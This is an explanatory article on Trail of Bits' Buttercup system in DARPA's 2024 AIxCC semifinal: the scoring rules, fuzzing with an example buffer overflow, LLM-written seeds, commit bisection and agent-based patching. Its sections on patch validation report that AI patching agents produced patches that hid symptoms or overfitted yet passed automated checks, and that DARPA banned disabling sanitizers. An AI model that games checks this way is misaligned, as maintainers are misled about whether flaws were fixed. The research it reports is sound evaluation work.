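# Trail of Bits' Buttercup in the 2024 semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

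## What did the semifinal require, and how was it scored?

Buttercup is a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities in other software without human help. The security firm Trail of Bits built it for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Buttercup 1.0 competed in the semifinal in August 2024 and was one of seven systems out of 42 to qualify for the final. Trail of Bits entered a largely rewritten version, Buttercup 2.0, in the final a year later.

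Trail of Bits had competed in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, an earlier tournament for fully automatic systems, where its entry, Cyberdyne, ranked second in the number of verified bugs found. In March 2024 DARPA chose the firm as one of seven small businesses to receive $1 million each towards an AIxCC entry, as Trail of Bits (2024) announced at the time. A team of nineteen engineers then built Buttercup 1.0 in about three months. DARPA was still revising the rules during that period, which often forced the team to redo parts of the system, according to an account Trail of Bits (2024) published on the day the semifinal opened.

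DARPA held AIxCC because open-source software, much of it written by volunteers, runs a large part of the country's critical infrastructure, including electricity and telecommunications. The agency wanted to know whether AI could find and repair flaws in that code automatically. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) put the prize money at $29.5 million: $1 million for each of the seven small businesses, $2 million for each of up to seven semifinal winners, and $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three in the final. DARPA (2023) merged a planned qualifying round into the semifinal, so a single event decided who reached the final. Teams could build from late March 2024 and had to submit their systems by 15 July. DARPA held the semifinal at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas, from 8 to 11 August.

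To reach the final, a team had to place in the top seven, outperform a baseline of publicly available tools, submit a technical report and agree to release its system as open source after the final. According to AIxCC's results page, each finalist also had to find more than one vulnerability, across more than one class.

### Fuzzing, through one small example

Fuzzing is the practice of running a program on very many generated inputs to see which make it fail. Suppose a C program reads records in which the first byte gives the length of a name and the name itself follows:

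```c
void read_name(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char name[16];
    if (size < 1) return;
    size_t len = data[0];         // length of the name
    if (size < 1 + len) return;   // record too short
    memcpy(name, data + 1, len);  // no check that len <= 16
}
```

The array `name` has room for 16 bytes, but the first byte of a record can be as high as 255. A record that starts with the value 40 and continues for another 40 bytes passes both checks, and `memcpy` then writes 24 bytes past the end of the array, overwriting whatever the program keeps there. An attacker who controls those 24 bytes can sometimes use this buffer overflow to take over the program.

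A harness is a small program that feeds the fuzzer's input into one part of the software under test. Here it would pass each input to `read_name`. The fuzzer also works better with a seed, a starting input that it mutates to make new ones. A sensible seed for this function is a valid record, the byte 5 followed by "Alice". The fuzzer flips bits, repeats stretches of bytes and runs the function on each result. Because the format is so simple, it soon produces an input with both a large first byte and enough data after it. When the input must carry a correct checksum or a particular series of commands, blind mutation can run for days without getting past the first check, and the quality of the seeds matters a great deal.

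A program that has overwritten 24 bytes may crash later, somewhere else, or not crash at all, so the flaw can be hard to notice. A sanitizer is a check built into a test version of the program that reports a given kind of error. AddressSanitizer, the usual one for buffer overflows, surrounds each buffer with forbidden memory and halts the program at the first write that lands there. An input that triggers a sanitizer through a harness is a proof of vulnerability, because anyone can run it again to reproduce the flaw.

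The semifinal also used sanitizers. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) lists those on which the organisers would model their own. They include AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects the use of uninitialised memory, another that detects undefined behaviour, two that detect memory errors in the Linux kernel, and Jazzer, a Java fuzzer whose checks also catch flaws such as command injection.

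### From challenge project to patch

Every system received the same five challenge projects, which were copies of real open-source software in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. The projects were the Linux kernel, the automation server Jenkins, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3 and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. DARPA told teams in advance that the kernel and Jenkins would appear and published practice challenges for them, but kept the competition harnesses secret.

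Each project came with its source code, one or more harnesses, a set of public tests, a script to build and run everything, and a Git repository, which stores a codebase's history as a sequence of recorded changes, or commits. The organisers had rewritten this history. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* describes one very large commit that held the starting code, followed by fewer than a hundred more. Only the commits after the first were in scope. Many were harmless. Some contained a planted vulnerability, never more than one per commit, and a few might contain a flaw that nobody had planted, which was worth the same points. Fewer than a third of the planted flaws could be derived from known ones. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) raised the concern, about the draft rules, that language models might have memorised known flaws.

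Suppose one of those commits had introduced `read_name`. To score for it, a system had to submit three things together:

- the proof of vulnerability, here the record that starts with 40;
- the identifier of the bug-inducing commit, the recorded change that introduced the flaw;
- the sanitizer that it expected the input to trigger.

A fuzzer supplies the first and, through the sanitizer's report, most of the third. A crash shows where the program failed but not which commit introduced the error, so an entrant that only fuzzed would have found crashing inputs but scored no points.

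The scoring server ran the input against a private set of sanitizers. If the expected sanitizer fired and the flaw still existed in the latest version of the code, the server accepted the discovery and returned an identifier for that vulnerability. It accepted only one discovery per commit and treated any others as duplicates, according to DARPA's instructions for the competition software, which Theori, another finalist, keeps in its public code archive. Duplicates were a hazard because a fuzzer that has found one flaw often produces hundreds of inputs that trigger it.

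The system could submit a patch only after the server had accepted its discovery of a flaw, because the patch had to include the identifier that the server issued. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the whole competition, lists among the semifinal's lessons that this rule disadvantaged systems that patched well but struggled to find flaws. The organisers dropped the rule for the final.

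The server applied each patch on its own to the latest version of the code and returned an error if the patch did not apply or the project no longer built. Otherwise it returned a success code, which did not show whether the patch had fixed the flaw. The tests that decided this were partly hidden and covered both the flaw and the project's ordinary functions. A system therefore had to judge whether a patch worked before submitting it, using the public tests and its own crashing inputs.

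DARPA also ruled out patches that would pass the tests without properly fixing the code. It gave the example of a double-free, an error in which a program releases the same memory twice. Removing every call to the release function would stop the error but would not be a proper fix. Disabling the sanitizer, or moving the faulty code into a separate process where the sanitizer could not check it, counted as malicious and could disqualify the team.

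### Limits on time, money and machines

The semifinal was a series of four-hour rounds, each with one challenge project. A system could not carry anything over between rounds in its shared workspace. For each project, it had $100 for language model queries and a cluster of three machines, each with 64 virtual processor cores and 256 gigabytes of memory. Its only internet access was through a proxy to approved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Teams could not train or fine-tune their own language models. Only vulnerabilities in C and Java counted, whereas the December 2023 draft, as Trail of Bits summarised it, included C, C++ and eight other languages.

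Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) estimates that feeding the source of the Linux kernel once through Claude 3 Haiku, the cheapest model available at $0.25 per million tokens (word fragments), would have cost about $130. That exceeded the $100 budget, so no system could show a model the whole of the largest project and ask for the bugs. The proxy also capped how much text each model would process per minute. In the June 2024 list, the caps were 300,000 tokens for GPT-4o, 80,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20,000 for the original GPT-4.

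The four-hour and $100 limits do not appear in version 3 of the scoring guide, dated 19 April 2024. The four-hour limit comes from DARPA's later instructions in the Theori archive, and the $100 limit comes from matching accounts by two competitors, Trail of Bits and Theori.

### The scoring formula

DARPA calculated each team's score as a product:

Team score = DM × AM × f(VDS, PRS)

VDS is the vulnerability discovery score and PRS is the program repair score, each summed over all vulnerabilities. AM is an accuracy multiplier and DM is a diversity multiplier.

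The two sums were simple counts. A discovery earned 1 if the input triggered the sanitizer that the system had named, and 0 if not. A patch earned 1 if it removed the flaw and all functionality tests still passed, and 0 otherwise. Difficulty earned no extra credit, so a flaw deep inside the kernel counted the same as a shallow one in a parser.

The function f then weighs the counts against each other:

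f = α · log₁₀(1 + VDS/α) + β · PRS

Here α and β are constants. Each patch adds β, while discoveries count logarithmically, so each one adds less than the one before. DARPA said it wanted to emphasize repair more heavily so that people would adopt the systems after the competition. That seems reasonable, since working patches leave a maintainer with far less to do than the same number of crash reports.

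The strength of the emphasis depends on the constants, and version 3 of the guide doesn't give their values. For any α, though, the first discovery adds less than 0.44 to f, because α · log₁₀(1 + 1/α) never exceeds 1/ln 10, or about 0.434. So if β was 0.44 or more, every successful patch would have been worth more than any discovery, before the multipliers.

The accuracy multiplier penalises guessing. It depends on n, the number of inaccurate submissions:

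AM = φ · σ((δ − n)/μ)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 1 down to 0 as n grows. The constant δ sets roughly how many errors a team could make before reaching the steep part of the curve, μ sets how steep that part is, and φ scales the result so that a team with no errors has a multiplier of exactly 1. At n = δ the multiplier has fallen to φ/2, a little over one half. Failed discoveries, duplicates, failed patches and second patches for the same vulnerability all counted as errors, but badly formatted submissions did not. The server did not report whether a patch had worked, so a team that submitted a second one could easily incur an error to replace a good patch.

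The diversity multiplier rewards breadth. It uses weakness classes, the types of flaw in a standard catalogue named the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE):

DM = 1 + log(1 + classes found)/(2 log(1 + all classes)) + log(1 + classes patched)/(2 log(1 + all classes))

Take a competition with seven classes, the number in DARPA's own illustration, and a system that finds flaws in three of them and patches flaws in two. Its multiplier is

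1 + log 4/(2 log 8) + log 3/(2 log 8) ≈ 1 + 0.333 + 0.264 ≈ 1.60

A system that finds and patches all seven classes reaches the maximum of 2. Because of the logarithm, each new class again adds less than the one before, from 0.167 for the first found to 0.032 for the seventh. A second flaw in the same class adds nothing here, though it still counts in f.

This example uses invented constants, α = 10 and β = 1, to show how the parts combine. A system that finds three flaws in three classes, patches two of them and makes no errors has f = 1.14 + 2 = 3.14 and a team score of about 5.0. Finding a fourth flaw in one of the same classes would raise the score to about 5.5. Patching the third flaw instead would raise it to about 6.9, because the patch adds a full point to f and a new class to the multiplier. With the real constants, the gap between these two gains may have been wider or narrower.

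If teams tied for a place in the final, the one with more scored patches advanced. If they were still tied, DARPA compared their validated real-world vulnerabilities, then their number of invalid submissions, and finally their speed.

The formula dates from the guide's release on 29 March 2024. Version 3, released three weeks later, changed only the specifications for machines, models and networking. DARPA wrote a separate guide for the final, the *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). The final's formula, as *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it, has neither a diversity multiplier nor a logarithm.

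## How did Buttercup combine fuzzing with language models to find vulnerabilities?

Buttercup's fuzzer found the inputs that made a program fail, and a language model wrote seeds that helped the fuzzer find them sooner. This division follows a rule that Trail of Bits published in March 2024, when it won its place in the small-business track. The team would use AI only where it suited the task best or where no conventional method existed. The firm expected an AI-only system to lose, because models are expensive to run and their errors compound. If five models work in sequence and each is independently right 90% of the time, the final result is right only about 59% of the time.

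### The evidence for the rule

Michael Brown, Buttercup's lead designer, had already helped build VulChecker, a machine-learning tool for finding flaws. It turns a program into a graph of machine-level instructions and the ways control and data pass between them. It then picks out each point where a given type of flaw could appear, such as each call that releases memory, and uses a neural network to classify the part of the graph that leads there as flawed or not. In *VulChecker*, Mirsky, Macon and colleagues (2023) tested the tool on 19 real C++ projects. It detected 24 known vulnerabilities, while a commercial static analyser, which examines code without running it, detected 4.

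Despite the totals, Trail of Bits concluded from this work only that machine learning should complement fixed rules, which take fewer resources to run. VulChecker did better on flaws that rules handle badly, such as integer overflow, in which a number exceeds the largest value its type can hold and wraps around. Cryptographic code does this on purpose, but the same behaviour is dangerous when calculating how much memory to reserve, and a simple rule cannot easily tell the two apart. VulChecker could also detect stack buffer overflows, like the one in `read_name`, but no better than conventional analysis. However, VulChecker is not a language model, and the tests covered only five types of memory and arithmetic flaw. An analyst who reviewed the 50 highest-ranked results from one version of the tool judged 50–80% of them correct, so a system using it would still have many false alarms to weed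 out.

In autumn 2023, Trail of Bits also helped the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, a government body that assessed the risks of advanced models, measure how well language models could attack computer systems. The firm rated the models against human novices, intermediates and experts, and estimated how much they would help a less skilled person. The models matched experts, or helped novices substantially, only on tasks that come down to writing, such as phishing emails. At finding vulnerabilities in source code, they performed like novices and gave real novices little help. Trail of Bits therefore planned not to use language models to identify or classify vulnerabilities. False alarms at that stage would also waste the patching work that followed.

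These results describe the models of 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since taken over the taskforce's work. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2023 could handle cyber tasks that need less than a year of experience, and models in 2025 began to complete tasks that typically need more than ten years. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people without any expertise can now solve hacking exercises that even technical users found very difficult with the chatbots of August 2025. In 2026 Trail of Bits described how GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing campaign for the compression library zlib in one day, a job that once took skilled researchers weeks. Brown also later said that language models had done better in Buttercup than he expected.

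### Building the project and writing seeds

Trail of Bits says in its articles and slides on version 1.0 that a language model wrote seeds, fuzzing tested the results, and the system identified commits that introduced bugs. The firm does not name the fuzzers or the models, or explain how the system located a commit. These details should be in the semifinal code, which it released in August 2025 alongside the article *Buttercup is now open-source!*. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* lists this code separately from the code for the final.

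The search for vulnerabilities starts with building the project. DARPA let systems change the compiler and its settings in each project's build script, so they could make test versions suited to their own fuzzers.

Buttercup relied on a fuzzer to find inputs that crash a program, rather than asking a language model to read the code and write them. Brown explained why in OpenSSF's *Buttercup’s Hybrid Approach* (2026), a podcast episode. In his view, language models are poor at writing inputs that crash a program, or even inputs that reach a particular point in it. Fuzzers do both well but slowly, and they look for any bug, whether or not it is a vulnerability. The seed generator was meant to speed up the fuzzer and steer it towards vulnerabilities.

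A seed can save the fuzzer a lot of time. Suppose `read_name` runs only if the input starts with the eight bytes `NAMEREC1`. Random bytes have one chance in 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, of matching. At 10,000 attempts per second on each of the semifinal's 192 virtual cores, a match would take about 300,000 years on average. If the seed is `NAMEREC1` followed by the byte 5 and "Alice", it already contains the header, so the fuzzer only has to raise the 5 above 16 and add enough data, which takes seconds.

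Many real fuzzers record the constants that a program compares with its input and copy them into new inputs, so a fixed header rarely holds them up for long. Structured formats are harder. *SeedSmith* (2026), a later study of seeds written by language models, describes a flaw in Poppler, a library that displays PDF files. Poppler crashes when it draws an ink annotation, a freehand mark on a page, whose list of strokes is malformed. The rest of the file has to be correct enough for Poppler to open it and reach the annotation. Random mutation could not discover the necessary syntax, but the language model had learned it from format specifications in its training data.

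Seeds generated by a language model don't always help, though. In the *SeedSmith* experiments, the fuzzer AFL++ took 17.1 hours to find one flaw in a video library with the default seeds and 19.6 hours with the model's. Another fuzzer, AFLRun, found the same flaw faster with the model's seeds, in 10.9 hours instead of 12.5. But AFLRun took 21.9 hours to find a flaw in an XML library with the default seeds, and ran out of time with the model's.

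Java challenges probably had more to gain from good seeds than C challenges did. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the challenges from the 2025 final, with 16 cores per harness and up to six hours per run. The fuzzing found 30 of the 40 C vulnerabilities but only 4 of the 23 in Java. They attribute the gap partly to poorer default seeds and partly to the fact that Java inputs often have to follow the rules of formats such as XML. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

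In version 2.0, the model wrote short Python programs that generated the seeds, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025). Zhang and colleagues found that the other finalists that used models for seeds did the same. A likely reason is that a program can calculate a length field or a checksum exactly, whereas a language model that writes the bytes itself often gets them wrong. It is unclear from the firm's accounts whether version 1.0 worked this way.

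Buttercup 2.0 used libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java. Both are standard in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. DARPA modelled the layout of the semifinal projects on OSS-Fuzz, so version 1.0 may well have used the same fuzzers. The Linux kernel would have needed a different setup, because libFuzzer runs in the same process as the code it tests.

By the time of the semifinal, none of the three permitted companies had released a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Trail of Bits still avoided these models in version 2.0 a year later, when they were available. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup*, the project's web page, credits the result in the final to "exclusively non-reasoning LLMs".

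### What a crash settles

Trail of Bits wrote in August 2024 that version 1.0 used fuzzing and other testing tools to check uncertain output from its models. Suppose a model writes a seed with a very long name because `read_name` might not check the length. If the guess is right, AddressSanitizer reports the overflow. If it is wrong, the system has wasted a fraction of a cent and a little fuzzing time. Either way, the system doesn't have to judge whether the model's reasoning was sound. A run without a crash is inconclusive, however, because the code may be safe or the seed may have missed the flaw.

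A real crash could still earn no points in the semifinal if the flaw was in the starting code or duplicated an earlier submission. Systems therefore needed a way to recognise duplicates.

Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), a set of conference slides, explains how version 2.0 identified crashes caused by the same flaw. It compared stack traces, which list the function calls in progress when a program fails. It discarded crashes whose traces matched earlier ones and grouped those with similar traces. It then merged any groups that a single patch fixed. Merging helps because one flaw can produce quite different traces. For example, if two parts of a program call `read_name`, an overflow in that function produces a different trace for each caller, but a single length check stops both crashes.

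The firm has not explained how version 1.0 handled duplicates. Under the semifinal rules, no commit contained more than one planted flaw, so a system could treat two crashes traced to the same commit as almost certain duplicates.

### Locating the bug-inducing commit

In March 2024, after Trail of Bits had written its concept paper, DARPA added the requirement to name the commit that introduced the bug. The firm's slides therefore show a step labelled "ID the BIC" (bug-inducing commit) as an addition to the original design.

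The usual way to find such a commit is binary search, which Git provides as the `bisect` command. The search needs an input that crashes the latest version of the program but not the starting version. The system builds the version halfway between them and runs the input. If the program crashes, the flaw was introduced at or before that commit; otherwise, it was introduced later. Each test rules out about half of the remaining commits. A hundred candidates shrink to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and then 1, so seven tests are enough. In general, n commits need about log₂ n tests, rounded up.

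Each test can require a new build. Zhang and colleagues measured build times from 16 seconds to just over eight minutes for projects in the final. At eight minutes each, seven builds would take almost an hour, or a quarter of a semifinal round. A system can save time by reusing earlier builds, since every search over the same history starts at the same midpoint.

A binary search through the commits finds the first one at which the input crashes the program, but the mistake may be older. If commit 30 adds a faulty function, `read_name`, but commit 60 is the first to pass outside data to it, the search returns commit 60. The organisers made such cases less likely by confining each planted flaw to a single commit. A system could also compare the functions in the stack trace with the lines that each commit changed, which requires no builds but gives a less certain answer. Trail of Bits did not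 specify in its articles and slides which method version 1.0 used, or whether it combined several.

Once it had identified the commit, Buttercup could submit its discovery. The commit also gave the patching agents a starting point for the repair.

### Machines, time and money

Trail of Bits took Buttercup's distributed design from Cyberdyne, its entry in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Each of Cyberdyne's many independent nodes could fuzz a program or apply symbolic execution, which treats the input as unknown and solves for values that lead to a chosen point in the code. The nodes divided the tournament's 131 programs among themselves, and several could work on the same one. A difficult program therefore did not hold up the others, and a node that failed lost only its own work. For AIxCC, the firm planned to add nodes that specialised in particular types of challenge.

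This design was less useful in the semifinal because each round had only one project and three machines. A system could not switch to another program when one proved difficult, but it could still fuzz several harnesses at once while other components wrote seeds or patches. DARPA ran the entries on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a cluster of machines, and teams could specify how many copies of each component to run.

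According to Trail of Bits, Version 1.0 shifted computing power between tasks during the four hours and worked on the most promising leads first. The firm did not explain how it ranked those leads or divided the $100 for queries. The hybrid design helped save money because fuzzing needs no queries. At Claude 3 Haiku's price, having a model read 10,000 tokens of source code cost a quarter of a cent, plus the cost of its answer. The fuzzer could then mutate the resulting seed for hours at no further charge.

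In version 2.0, hundreds of fuzzing processes each picked a harness, fuzzed it briefly and moved on. Other processes merged their inputs into a shared collection, and the language models added inputs too. In an unscored practice round before the final, a problem with the length of a filename affected all the fuzzing processes and stopped version 2.0 after 3 of 18 challenges.

### Seed generation in version 2.0

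Version 2.0 had three seed-generation tasks, and in all of them the model could look up functions and types in the project before it wrote an input:

- **Init** wrote the first seeds for a harness, so that the fuzzer started with inputs that exercised it.
- **Explore** wrote inputs to cover more of a chosen function.
- **Vuln discovery** had the model look for vulnerabilities itself, by exploring the code, forming hypotheses and testing them with inputs meant to cause a crash.

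In March 2024, Trail of Bits planned not to use language models to identify vulnerabilities, but Buttercup's vuln discovery task did use them. As in the earlier plan, a suspected flaw still had to be confirmed with a crashing input. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the other finalists' systems first listed suspected flaws and filtered the list, whereas Buttercup had the model choose what to attack as it wrote the input. The fuzzer could use failed attempts as seeds.

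The model also received guidance on particular classes of weakness. Trail of Bits had listed seeds tailored to each class among the things that might have helped in the semifinal. Such seeds suit flaws like path traversal, in which an attacker uses a sequence such as `../` to reach files outside the permitted folder. A language model has been trained on many examples of these attacks, which a fuzzer that changes bytes at random is unlikely to produce.

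Finding vulnerabilities was the most expensive of the three tasks, and the final's larger budget made it easier to afford. Each team had $50,000 for queries across 53 projects, or about $940 per project, compared with $100 in the semifinal.

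## How did Buttercup write and check its patches?

Language models wrote Buttercup's patches, and conventional tools checked them. Trail of Bits had models write the patches because no conventional tool did this well. Older repair programs tried many small edits, such as deleting or copying a line, until one passed the tests. They struggled when a fix needed code that did not already exist in the program. Researchers also lacked a standard benchmark for newer methods, which slowed work on AI repair. Eight months after the semifinal, Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) addressed this with a benchmark of 136 C and C++ flaws found by fuzzing.

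Fixing a known flaw also suits a language model. Brown said in the same episode of OpenSSF's *What’s in the SOSS?* (2026) that the team used models on small problems where it had plenty of context and tools to check the answer. By the time Buttercup began a patch, it had a crashing input, a sanitizer report and the commit that introduced the flaw. Brown compared the model to a junior developer, who would probably build a whole application badly but can usually fix a bug.

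Another advantage for the models in this competition was that their training data included the open-source projects DARPA used, and therefore much of the code around the planted flaws. Private code would be harder to patch. Brown had still expected patching to be difficult, and Buttercup patched a larger share of the flaws than he had expected in both the semifinal and the final.

### The repair loop in version 1.0

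Version 1.0 used several interacting agents, which are language models given a role, and often tools, within a larger program. According to Trail of Bits, the agents analysed, debugged and improved patches using feedback from validation. Brown says the team took the idea from early papers on dividing complex problems among agents, at a time when most people still used language models through a chat window. The firm's articles and slides do not describe the individual agents.

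With the script and tests that came with each project, a system could work through these steps:

1. Collect the sanitizer's report, the code it points to and the bug-inducing commit.
2. Have a model propose a change to the source code.
3. Build the patched project.
4. Rerun the proof of vulnerability and see whether a sanitizer still reports an error.
5. Run the project's public tests.
6. If any step fails, return the error messages to the agents and try again.

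Knowing which commit introduced the flaw also makes it possible to revert the whole commit. That would remove the flaw, but also any feature the commit had added, which the hidden tests might check.

As an illustration, take `read_name` again, with its 16-byte array. Suppose that the program then adds the name to a list, and that one of the project's tests expects a 16-character name to appear there. The proof of vulnerability is a record that declares a 40-byte name. A model might first add this line before the copy:

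```c
if (len >= sizeof(name)) return;
```

The project builds, and the 40-byte record no longer triggers AddressSanitizer. But the test fails, because the new line also rejects names of exactly 16 bytes. C programmers often reserve the last byte of an array for a marker that ends the text, so this is a natural mistake. The loop sends the agents the name of the failed test and the missing entry, and a second attempt changes one character:

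```c
if (len > sizeof(name)) return;
```

Now the function rejects the 40-byte name and accepts the 16-byte one, so the patch passes both checks.

### Patches that pass the checks but are wrong

A much worse patch, such as `if (len == 40) return;`, would also have passed. It would have blocked the known crashing input without failing any tests, but a 41-byte name would still overflow the array. A more plausible mistake is to check the length in one function that calls `read_name` and leave another caller unprotected. DARPA called this problem overfitting and warned that methods which generate patches and then validate them, as Buttercup's loop does, are prone to it.

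DARPA's hidden test suite included inputs that reached known vulnerable code paths, as well as more functionality tests. The organisers also planned to run additional analysis tools on the patches. Systems received only the tests that came with the original open-source projects, but the organisers had added features to those projects, so a patch could break an added feature without failing any public test. DARPA did not measure whether a patch introduced a new vulnerability, and it had dropped a planned score for code formatting.

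Zhang and colleagues measured how often wrong patches pass automated checks. They gave two patching agents the true crashing inputs for the 63 vulnerabilities in the 2025 final. One agent was Claude Code, a general coding tool, and the other was a simple program specialised in security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two reviewers then examined the patches that built correctly, stopped the crash and passed the tests. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%).

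Some of these patches hid the symptom. To stop an infinite loop, for instance, an agent would cap the number of iterations without fixing the error that kept the loop running. Others changed the program's behaviour in ways the tests did not cover. A patch to the image library libavif produced the wrong colours along edges, and one to the archive library Commons Compress rewrote links that it should only have checked. In the network analyser Wireshark, some patches used the length given in a packet without checking it, much the same mistake as in `read_name`.

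These figures come from other agents and later projects, so they do not give an error rate for Buttercup 1.0. But they show that many wrong patches can pass its three basic checks (build, rerun and test), even with a better model than any available in the semifinal.

### When to submit

The semifinal server did not report whether patches worked, and failed patches lowered the score, so a system had good reason to wait before submitting one. Patches did not lose value during the four hours, and speed counted only as the last tie-breaker. A system could hold a finished patch while the fuzzer looked for more inputs that triggered the same flaw, then test the patch against those too. But if the system failed before the end of the round, it would lose any patch it had not yet submitted.

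Submitting a patch early and correcting it later was rarely worthwhile. Suppose a first patch has an 80% chance of working, and a second would work in half of the cases where the first fails. Submitting both would turn a failed repair into a successful one 10% of the time, but the second submission would count as an error every time. Trail of Bits has not said what rule Buttercup 1.0 followed for submitting patches.

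The final changed this calculation. According to Zhang and colleagues, a patch was worth 6 points at the start of a challenge and 3 at the deadline. Its value fell by half a point per hour in the six-hour challenges, which were based on a recent code change, and by a quarter of a point per hour in the twelve-hour challenges, which covered a whole codebase. Rushing was also risky, because a patch had to stop every crashing input that any team had submitted for the flaw. Trail of Bits built version 2.0 to exploit this rule by submitting inputs that might defeat its rivals' patches.

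### The patcher in version 2.0

Version 2.0 kept version 1.0's high-level design, so it is a reasonable guide to the earlier patcher's general approach but not to its individual agents.

Zhang and colleagues describe four agents in version 2.0. One works out the root cause of the crash, another retrieves relevant code, another writes the patch, and a reflection agent studies failed attempts and advises on what to change. Trail of Bits' slides group the work into three roles: software engineer, security engineer and quality engineer. According to the firm's article on the open-source release, the version for general users has seven agents. These descriptions probably divide much the same process into different numbers of parts.

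Ordinary code, rather than a model, managed most of the hand-offs between agents, which Trail of Bits says gave it more control over the process. The models chose the next step mainly when something went wrong, since different failures call for different responses. If a patch to `read_name` did not compile, the writing agent could correct the syntax. If the patch compiled but the program still crashed, the diagnosis might be wrong, and the root-cause agent would need to look again.

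The patcher gives the model a piece of code, labelled with its name and file path, and the model returns the old code together with the new. A program can then find the old code in the file and produce the patch in the required format. This probably avoids many trivial failures, because a patch file must match the surrounding lines exactly and language models often miscount those lines when they write one themselves. Like the seed generator, the patcher can also look up functions and types elsewhere in the project.

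Version 2.0 also used more crashing inputs, up to 15 per sanitizer, both to diagnose the flaw and to test each patch. In the `read_name` example, inputs that arrived through both callers would expose a patch that protected only one caller. The check could still miss a faulty patch if the fuzzer had not found an input that exposed it. Buttercup did not fuzz the patched program again or ask a model to judge whether the patch had fixed the cause.

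The team chose mid-tier models because it believed they were good enough once it had broken the problem into small tasks. Virtualization Review's *AIxCC Find and Fix Flaws in Software Automatically* (2025) lists the team's favourites as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and says the team kept costs low so that open-source projects with small budgets could use the system. The patcher's preferred model was GPT-4.1, but it could also call Claude. Trail of Bits spent about $21,100 on models in the final, including about $600 on OpenAI's. If the patcher mostly used GPT-4.1, writing patches accounted for less than 3% of the total.

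It is hard to tell how much dividing the work among agents helped. The simple security agent in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had no separate root-cause step, but it produced valid patches for 31 of the 63 vulnerabilities, and Claude Code did so for 33. Both had ideal conditions, with correct crashing inputs and three runs each. The finalists' systems patched 16 vulnerabilities that neither agent could, but they differed from these agents in many other ways. Brown has noted that newer reasoning models break a large problem into parts by themselves, which was much of the work Buttercup's designers had done by hand.

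### Rival designs

Team Atlanta, which won the final, relied on a variety of agents instead of one carefully ordered process. It had eight patching agents, six of its own and two open-source ones. Two of them ran in two versions with different models, for a total of ten. The team expected different designs to succeed on different flaws. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* explains that the system ran the agents one after another on each vulnerability and adopted the first patch that worked. A drawback is that slow builds leave less time for each attempt. In one Wireshark challenge, the build used up most of the 30 minutes allowed per vulnerability, and the system failed to patch a flaw that one of its agents could fix in the laboratory.

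The table compares five finalists, using data from Zhang and colleagues. All five also built the patched project and ran its tests. Accuracy is the share of a team's submitted patches that counted as correct.

| System | How it wrote patches | Crashing inputs used before submission | Further checks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttercup 2.0 | Specialised agents in a mostly fixed order | Up to 15 per sanitizer | None | 79.2% |
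| Team Atlanta | Eight different agents | All | A model judged the patch | 83.8% |
| Shellphish | One full agent and one simpler, single-attempt patcher | Up to 20 per vulnerability | A model judged the patch; five minutes of fuzzing | 100% |
| Theori | A patching agent that could put questions about the code to another agent | All | None | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | One agent design with 23 strategies | Up to 5 | A model judged patches made without a crashing input, and the system fuzzed them for 25 seconds | 23.3% |

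Shellphish's extra fuzzing may partly explain its perfect record, but Zhang and colleagues think the particular flaws it patched also helped. Theori tested its patches on every crashing input it had and still scored poorly, so thorough testing alone does not explain the differences. Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's errors were concentrated in one or two challenges, probably because parallel attempts produced duplicates that the systems failed to remove.

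Buttercup never submitted a patch without a crashing input. This gave it at least one test for every patch, but it could not repair flaws that its fuzzer had failed to reach. Theori and Fuzzing Brain sometimes submitted patches for suspected flaws they had not triggered, which the final's rules allowed. Trail of Bits understood from interviews with the teams that Theori would submit up to two such patches for each one backed by a crashing input.

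## How did Buttercup perform, and how well did its design hold up?

Buttercup 1.0 patched at least six vulnerabilities in the semifinal, a strong result given that all the teams together patched 15. However, DARPA never published the scores.

The organisers had planted 59 vulnerabilities in the five projects. Together, the systems found 22 of them and patched 15, 11 in C code and 4 in Java (DARPA, 2024). They found flaws in every project and patched some in all but one, probably the Linux kernel. Wheeler (2024), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, described many fixes in Nginx, a few in most other projects and a struggle with the kernel. lkmidas (2025), a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, says in *Two-year Recap* that no other team found a kernel flaw.

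Team Atlanta's system also found a null pointer dereference in SQLite3, a bug in which a program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing. The organisers had planted every other flaw found in the semifinal. Each of the seven finalists received $2 million.

Accounts differ on how many teams took part. Just after the event, Trail of Bits counted 39 and DARPA wrote of "nearly 40" systems, but later accounts say 42. *Hack to the Future*, Woeste's 2026 review of the competition, says the organisers accepted 42 submissions. Perhaps a few of those teams never delivered a working system, but no one has explained the difference.

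### Buttercup's record in the semifinal

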